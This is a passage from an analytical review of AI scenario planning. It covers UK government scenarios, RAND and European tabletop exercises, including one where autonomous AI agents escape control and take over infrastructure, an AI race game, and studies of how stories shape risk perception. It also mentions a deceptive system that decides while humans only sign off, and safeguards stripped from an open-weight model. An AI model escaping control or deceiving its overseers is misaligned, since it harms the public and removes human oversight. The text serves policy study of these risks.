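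Opinion about when advanced AI will arrive has changed. The favoured estimate of 20–40 years put its arrival between about 2042 and 2062. Four years later, three of the five British scenarios had AI matching most people at most mental tasks by 2030.

### Leaving out the British government

The scenarios also assume that the British government introduces no new policies, so officials can use them as a baseline for judging what difference a new law would make.

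Suppose a law required a person to approve every important decision an AI system makes. It would add little burden in Slow Burn, where people already check much of the work, and would mostly confirm existing practice in Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier, criminals using downloaded models would ignore it. In Transformation Economy, managers would comply by approving everything. In Take-Off, the law could do harm, because the signatures would reassure the public while a deceptive system in effect made the decisions. The office calls this exercise stress-testing. In this case, it suggests that a right to refuse achieves little unless the person who holds it has the knowledge and time to use it.

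The assumption also makes Britain look more helpless than it might be. In Take-Off, the American government forms its partnership and China nationalises its AI industry, while Britain only suffers the consequences. The office also applies the assumption inconsistently. In Augmented Growth, an alliance that includes Britain agrees on safety standards and AI transforms public services, and both would require decisions by British ministers. The office itself wrote in its first set of scenarios that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Four months after the update, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced measures to expand British AI firms and protect the country from threats.

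A more serious limitation is that a scenario without a government response cannot show whether people who had lost influence could regain it. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests and AI is the decisive political issue, but no election brings in a government that acts on it. The scenario is a good example for critics who say that scenarios leave out social resistance, though the office left it out on purpose.

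The scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* include government responses. The five main ones are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. They are arranged by whether AI research speeds itself up or progress is gradual, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the "Decentralised mayhem" ending of Plateau, a research group removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, and hackers use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. In response, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of large models, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency emergency powers. But nobody can recall the copies already online, and small businesses end up paying the makers of closed models for protection.

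Unlike the British set, this ending can show a government response that arrives too late and leaves people dependent on a different group of companies. But a reader who wants to test the ban cannot see how events would have gone without it. In another CFG ending, "Silicon blackmail", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. The British government faces a milder version of this in Transformation Economy.

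The similarities between these sets are weak evidence that they describe the right dangers, because some people contributed to more than one set. CFG consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*. Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised both CFG and the British team.

### Whether the scenarios changed a policy

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios to health services. Officials asked, among other things, whether Britain should build or buy its AI and whether the health system could become locked in to one supplier. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, then revised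 the scenarios in response.

The department treated advanced AI as a certainty and left out the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. This was in effect a judgement about how likely they were, though the scenarios were designed to avoid such judgements. It also removed the future in which attackers frequently disrupt critical infrastructure, which hospitals have good reason to prepare for.

In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, called for a plan to secure Britain's independence in AI. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reported the council's warning that the country could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer". That is close to the dependence described in Transformation Economy, and the Treasury announced its package five days after the article appeared. But the timing does not show that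 the scenarios influenced the council or the Treasury, since worry about relying on American technology is common and has other causes. Better evidence would be a record of what officials intended before they worked through the scenarios, what they decided afterwards and why they changed their minds. Crisis role-play comes closer to this, because participants have to make decisions that researchers can write down.

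## RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked 50 people to advise an imaginary President during a crisis in which AI agents had escaped human control and spread through the world's digital infrastructure. Tabletop exercises like this one deal mostly with the government's response, which the British scenarios leave out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting that spring.

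### The Day After method

The format is more than 30 years old. *“The Day After ...” Study*, by Millot, Molander and Wilson, describes exercises from 1993 about the spread of nuclear weapons. From January to June 1995, RAND used the same method for exercises about attacks on computer networks. The players were senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996).

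The current series is about artificial general intelligence. Players face a prepared crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. The crisis unfolds over two turns. In each, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss their aims and options, and recommend a course of action. Notetakers record what the players want to know, which powers they wish they had and which plans they think someone should already have written. Some groups also do "backcasting", in which they consider what people could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

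A session lasts two hours and involves ten to 16 players, who don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at an average of 13 or 14 players per session. According to RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games*, the centre responsible for the series has run hundreds of simulations in total.

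Smith and colleagues chose this approach because they expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises. If they are right, officials will have to make important decisions quickly, so it is useful to find out in advance what those officials would lack.

### Who played

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, including seven who had held very senior posts, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts. The officials' agencies included the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence services.

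The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Each player represented the interests of an assigned post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

### Turn one: an attack with no known author

The first briefing describes a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

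In all four runs, the players tried to work out who had most likely carried out the cyberattack, because almost everything else depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
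| An AI agent that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

The players considered mobilising against China incompatible with partnering with it. If officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible and a 40 per cent chance that a runaway AI is, they cannot split their response in the same proportions. A wrong guess could also be very harmful, since mobilising against China would drive away the partner they needed most if an AI was responsible.

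The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for discussing uncontrolled AI. That would make the responses somewhat less incompatible, because hostile governments can still exchange information, as Washington and Moscow did over their Cold War hotline.

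Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which ones they could safely turn off. Private companies own most of the equipment, and some of the robots would have come from manufacturers abroad. Players also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

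### Turn two: agents that answer to nobody

About a week later in the game, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in all four runs wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could also wreck the equipment they were trying to save. All four groups thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also assumed that much critical infrastructure was already compromised and might be hard to recover, and they wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

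Other concerns came up in only some runs:

- One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network, so the government would need another way to reach companies and allies.
- Two groups discussed the public's reaction. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled the question.
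- Two groups considered requiring shutdown switches in machines and raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets officials stop a robot might also let an intruder stop it.

These differences are hard to interpret because RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, and a group that did not mention telephones may have run out of time. Smith and colleagues also organise their results by topic and do not set out each group's final recommendations, so readers cannot compare the decisions of the all-official group with those of the groups made up mostly of analysts.

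Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, so they mainly asked for things a government would need beforehand. They wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly and trace its origin. They also wanted infrastructure that could survive a large attack, with secure communications and backups, and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines.

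The request for rapid analysis is hard to meet. Players noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies and that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing. In every run, at least some players wanted AI to help defend against future attacks. That could be necessary if the attacks moved too fast for people, but officials would then need a way to know whether the defending system was still working for them. The committee in *AI 2027* has this problem with Agent-5.

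### What the script decides in advance

Nothing the players do in turn one can stop the agents from spreading. Even if a group recommended immediately shutting down every suspect data centre, the agents would still be everywhere in the second briefing. How much access people have lost is therefore set in advance by the script, and the players' pessimism is partly a reaction to it. They judged that a response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread this far, which is not evidence that uncontrolled agents could reach that point.

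*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. An exercise that begins after the agents have spread cannot test how much it would help to detect them earlier.

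The script also lets the players keep some access that they might lose in a real attack. Their meeting takes place as planned, the expert's briefing is reliable, and intelligence agencies correctly identify the attacker within a week. In a real attack on this scale, officials might not be able to reach one another or trust what they read, much as an outage at Facebook cut engineers off from the tools they needed to fix it. In the terms used by Chin and colleagues, the attack in the exercise damages the government's ability to intervene but leaves its ability to sense largely intact. The exercise may therefore overestimate both how far the agents would get and how much officials would know.

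RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Varying how far the agents have spread would also be useful. They might control a single data centre in one version, a tenth of the power grid in another, and as much as they do in the current script in a third. If players in the first two versions could agree on a response that seemed workable, the results would roughly indicate how early officials would have to act.

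### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers, so a much higher proportion of participants had government experience than in Robot Insurgency.

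The crisis is also different, with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has publicly backed and funded, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. The model has not escaped anyone's control, and its developer can still restrict who uses it.

That gives the ministers some influence, but to use it against the developer they would have to admit that they had backed a company without supervising it properly, and they would damage a business they regard as a national asset. They also have no independent way to assess the model, so they rely on the developer's account of how dangerous it is.

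In turn two, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem, because criminals can switch to the new model, which anyone can run. The ministers have lost their influence over who can use the technology, although the water, power and telephones may still be working. As in Robot Insurgency, this loss is scripted and happens whatever they decided in turn one.

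Both exercises found that governments lacked independent technical knowledge, did not know which infrastructure was most exposed and could not arrange international cooperation quickly enough. The American players asked who had attacked them, while the Europeans debated whether the attacks were a national crisis. They therefore wanted to agree in advance on what would make an AI incident a national emergency. They also suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers, which would work on a company like the one behind FlowGPT but not on agents that nobody controls.

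The similar findings are somewhat more credible because different people reached them in different crises. But RAND designed both exercises using the same method, which prompts players to discuss what they lack, so the players were likely to ask for something.

### Intelligence Rising: losing control by choice

In *Intelligence Rising*, players' decisions help cause the catastrophe. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each.

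Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and a large technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, almost anything from a treaty to a blockade, and divides its research effort between making AI more powerful and making it safer. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep their choices secret. The facilitator then works out the combined result, sometimes with dice.

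The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe. More than one team often deploys one on the final turn, and each then rolls separately. One unsafe system is enough to ruin the outcome for everybody. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance that two were both safe would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent.

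No team in these games delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players had discussed the dangers during the game. Teams that fell behind often attacked the leader. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone usually broke the agreement. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had the most advanced systems, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The games therefore suggest that restraint is much easier before the final stage of a race.

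Governments usually fell behind in the game, partly because of its rules. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, to show players that it might be quicker than they expected. They also designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. The governments' poor results are therefore not very informative.

The refusal to delay is more interesting, because no rule required a team to deploy. But a team that reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn has little reason to wait, since the game will end before it sees any benefit. Real companies and governments expect to exist the following year, so they have more reason to wait. Running the game without telling players how many turns it has would show how much knowing the final turn affects their decision.

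Three people helped to design the game, ran it and then wrote about it, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that this may have biased their conclusions. In Robot Insurgency, separate notetakers recorded each discussion, which makes the record more dependable, but the players had much less freedom to change events.

### What an exercise can establish

Tabletop exercises are good at revealing missing information. The players in Robot Insurgency needed a list of vulnerable infrastructure but could not produce one, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. The lack of such a list is a problem whether or not an attack by uncontrolled AI is likely, because the list would also help after an ordinary cyberattack.

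An exercise can also point to missing powers. If no participant knows who could order a robot manufacturer to disable its products, the power may not exist, or it may exist in a law that none of them has read. A lawyer would have to determine which. Either would cause trouble in an emergency, but new legislation is needed only if the power doesn't exist. Otherwise, a better briefing is enough.

Disagreements are useful too, especially when they persist after everyone has heard the same facts. Before a crisis, a government would have time to consult engineers and the police, and could settle the dispute over whether civilians should destroy machines.

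A single exercise is less useful for deciding which preparations matter most, because it tests only the crisis its designers chose. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the example of Britain, which planned for pandemic influenza and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. They propose testing each government capability against many scenarios. They vary four kinds of AI crisis by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight scenarios of each kind and 32 in all.

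In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all would work is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. This may help explain why the players in Robot Insurgency were so pessimistic. However, the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and they treat the results as illustrations.

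### What it cannot establish

An exercise cannot show how likely its crisis is, because the players have to accept the premise. In 2005 the CIA ran a simulation with about 75 people in which a cyberattack caused disruption on the scale of the September 2001 attacks. Los Angeles Times' *CIA Conducts a Cyber-War Exercise* noted that American counterterrorism experts considered such effects highly unlikely, but the simulation's results did not depend on whether they were right. RAND's Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026. No attack of this kind happened in that period, but this doesn't count against the exercise because RAND was not making a forecast.

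The number of exercises with similar plots is not evidence that such events are likely, because designers read the same research and borrow from one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues used such exercises in drafting *AI 2027*.

An exercise also can't show what real officials would do. Players in a two-hour game aren't exhausted, frightened for their families or worried about losing their jobs, and they face no consequences for recommending that an attack be treated as an act of war. Two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, and RAND chose the officials partly for their interest in AI. Role-playing also introduces errors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their mostly Western players were less comfortable playing China, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

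More runs would help with some of these problems, though they would not make the premise any more likely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of another crisis in the series, with 119 participants. With that many runs and participants, RAND might be able to see whether officials and analysts tend to choose differently, provided that it kept the script the same.

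Exercises may also change the opinions they record. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) observed in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* that players in the cyberspace exercises of the 1990s took the threat far more seriously the more they learned about it and debated it. The players may have been correcting an earlier mistake, or reacting to hours spent in a vivid story about an attack. One way to tell would be to give a second group the same technical information but a scenario in which the defences held.

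## How stories and scenarios affect what people expect

A scenario can change people's expectations by pointing out something they had missed. It can also make an outcome feel more likely than the evidence warrants. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this second effect on 115 participants, mostly professional analysts who should have been hard to mislead, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

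One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations that year. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since a suspension could also happen without an invasion. Yet the average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

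Causes and motives seem to be a large part of why added detail makes a scenario seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man chosen at random for a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 58 per cent chose it. When the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, the share fell to 29 per cent.

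In another test, students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a man with a past conviction for smuggling. When the murder was listed without a motive, 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. That rose to 50 per cent among students whose list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Adding the motive makes the conclusion less probable, because it excludes murders committed for other reasons, but it also makes the murder easier to believe. Scenario writers supply causes and motives at nearly every step because readers would struggle to follow the story without them.

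The forecasters who read about Poland may have had a good reason for their higher estimate. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and the mention of Poland may have made them realise that an invasion was a real possibility. The other group's mistake would then have been failing to imagine one. This cannot explain the heart-attack answers, because those students saw both statements side by side. But it could explain part of the result in Istanbul, and a scenario may similarly alert its readers to a real possibility they had overlooked.

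A reader can reduce both problems by estimating the chance of a story and then the chance of its outcome by any route, which must be at least as high. For example, someone who gives the race ending of *AI 2027* a 5 per cent chance must give at least a 5 per cent chance to people losing control of AI by 2030.

### Long chains and separate routes

A long story can be unlikely even if every step is convincing. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to predictions about technology, and asks how a futurist who predicts an arms race knows that China will be involved.

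The 35 per cent is the chance that everything happens as written, but the same outcome may be possible without all of those events. A town could lose control of its waterworks because the supplier goes bankrupt, the last hand operator retires, a contract fixes the software's targets, an intruder changes the passwords or false fault reports overwhelm the engineers. Suppose each of these independently has a 10 per cent chance of happening over some period. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

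Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities will favour outcomes that follow from a plausible sequence of events over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A reader of one detailed story could therefore overestimate how likely that story is and underestimate the general danger.

The 41 per cent figure depends on the routes being independent. If all five could only happen together, through a single cause such as the supplier's collapse, the chance is only 10 per cent. If no two could happen in the same period, it is 50 per cent. Critch's versions of the production web all rely on competition defeating human oversight, so they add much less to the total chance than the same number of unrelated dangers would.

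### Good stories as bad evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, good-story bias, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. People's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, which tend to depict entertaining futures, so Bostrom advised people to suspect that they overestimate how likely those futures are. A disaster with no warning, villain or survivors would make a poor film, but that doesn't make it less likely.

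The same bias can affect serious books. An expert interviewed for Chubb and colleagues' *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The expert thought these stories made the subject easy to discuss, but that does not show that superintelligence is the greatest risk.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* objects to people citing *The Terminator* in discussions of AI as if it were a historical case. He worried that a film could influence even people who know it is fiction, by giving them a starting point from which they adjust too little.

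That is a sound objection to using stories to estimate probabilities. But people cannot estimate the chance of an outcome they have never thought of, and stories can bring it to mind. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Utility managers who have never thought about their last manual operator retiring would benefit from a story about it, even if the story is unlikely to come true. A one-line warning might work as well, although fewer people would probably remember it.

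### Imagining a good future is harder

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguished what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, none taking science, engineering or mathematics degrees. Each student described a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. The interviewers asked separately what the student thought would actually happen.

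More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. Their bad futures included uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, and one student answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, and mentioned better health care, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap, and attribute it to the abundance of dystopian stories and the shortage of detailed hopeful ones.

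Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Another student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it, probably because they had picked up the plot from jokes and conversations.

Most of the students thought that science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so negative. Vicsek and Pinter also note that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. If so, writers who borrow a familiar plot to attract readers may make their warning less credible.

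Interviews like these cannot show that films caused the imagination gap. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment in any subject, because it involves more events. Similar interviews about the future of medicine or farming would help show whether AI is unusual. The students in the later interviews, many of whom had used ChatGPT, also relied less on films and more on their own experience.

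As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works out the steps that would lead to it. RAND's players used the same technique but started from a crisis.

### Films and opinions about AI

People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from other people in many ways, so comparing the two groups' opinions cannot show how the films affected them. An experiment can show an effect by varying what people see or read.

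In a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not change the answers. They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half of the sample answered these questions first, as a reminder of the films, and half answered them after the questions about weapons. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole either.

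People who had seen many of the films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. The films may not be the cause, since people who already worry about machines may enjoy films about them. But the keenest viewers were more strongly opposed when they were asked about films first, which suggests that being reminded of the films affected them. Young and Carpenter concluded that films may matter to a small group of fans but have no measurable effect on most people. Their study did not test the effect of years of watching, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up with or without such films.

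Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, varied both text and pictures in a survey of 1,936 American adults. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither. Each person also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly-looking robots, or the film villains Skynet and Ultron.

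On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, whose average was 2.50. The images had no clear effect by themselves but mattered a little in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful statement with Alexa and Siri to 2.22 for the alarming one with the film villains. Those are the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, so the gap between them probably overstates the usual effect.

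The result is still relevant to a complaint from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology risks. Early articles about its AI work all seemed to include a Terminator, according to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. In the experiment, such a picture had little effect on its own, but support for AI was lowest when it accompanied a text about the end of humanity, which is how a newspaper would probably use it.

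The experiment tested the effects of a sentence and a glance at a picture, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a two-hour film. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, found that the influence of science fiction is complex and depends heavily on context.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

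One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

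In the second experiment, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was partly an attempt to repeat such findings. On this evidence, catastrophic headlines seem unlikely to distract the public much from immediate harms.

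The experiments cannot rule out distraction in newspapers and legislatures. A person can rate one danger as serious without rating another as less so, but a newspaper has limited space and a legislature has limited time. Critics who worry that editors and politicians will neglect one danger for another would need evidence about news coverage and public spending.

### Reading a warning, or hearing one

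Longer warnings have produced larger changes, but in studies with weaker designs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 97 Americans for their opinions before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading, participants judged AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing.

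The survey included statements about losing control of AI, such as that people might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Hou and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether the articles had changed agreement with these statements.

These comparisons had no control group, because Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers. Another 718 people in the same study, who read neutral articles about AI and took the same surveys, could have served as a control group. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions also differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of any change.

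The neutral articles were for a separate test of wording. Half of the versions described AI in human terms, for example by referring to how models "think", and half avoided such language. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' opinions. What a text says about AI therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses human terms, at least after one reading.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

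The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People chose from wide ranges, so this was a move of one step, from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one up. The mean rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

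The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. The survey is a useful record of one evening, but it cannot show how a typical audience would respond or whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

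Randomised studies of shorter texts have found much smaller effects. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The survey asked how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. About half read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Three-quarters of the participants said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI, so the descriptions may have contained little new to them.

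Attaching a date to a prediction may not do much to change what people expect either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which three groups read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group got no date. The dates barely changed what people believed, and Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". A short text about jobs is very different from *AI 2027*, but the result suggests that readers alarmed by that forecast are probably responding to more than the year in its title.

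### Making the danger personal

Campaigners often recommend telling a story about one person. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, people who read about an identifiable victim were slightly more concerned than people who read statistics about victims. The individual stories were also more vivid, which seemed to explain almost all of the difference.

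Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make a related case against messages about extinction. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between such messages and their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about more personal harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They work for organisations with a professional interest in mobilising the public, so an independent test would be valuable.

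*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious experiment, in which people wrote stories about their own lives with an AI system. The system asked about each person's circumstances and used the answers to begin the story. The person then continued it, accepting or ignoring the system's suggestions for the next few words. In one study, 1,007 people were given a scenario in which cuts to medical training led to a 14-month wait for a specialist. In another, 894 people were given one in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. None of the stories were about an AI takeover.

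The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story about the same policy, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences between groups in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Compared with | Medical training | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
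| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote about a satellite attack supported action more strongly than about 71 per cent of those who read the expert's story. For medical training, the figure is 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent that would mean no effect. Making a risk feel close therefore did not reliably change what people wanted the government to do.

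Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on opinions about satellites, a less politically divisive subject. The difference may also have other causes. The study of medical training used two policy questions, while the study of satellites used seven, which were more sensitive. The expert's story about medicine was also about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the writers imagined waiting for care, so the two groups differed in more than whether they wrote or read.

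The satellite study is more relevant here because it concerns people who suddenly lose a system they depend on. Effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, as at the Harvard talk. If that pattern holds generally, scenarios probably influence newcomers more than the specialists who most often read them.

### Rebellion and slow exclusion

Most of these studies deal with sudden or violent dangers. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, Bingaman and colleagues used film villains and the end of humanity, and Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about catastrophe. Kestin and Soares combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, so it is unclear which one respondents had in mind. A respondent who expected to live comfortably in a world run by machines might or might not have counted that as severe disempowerment.

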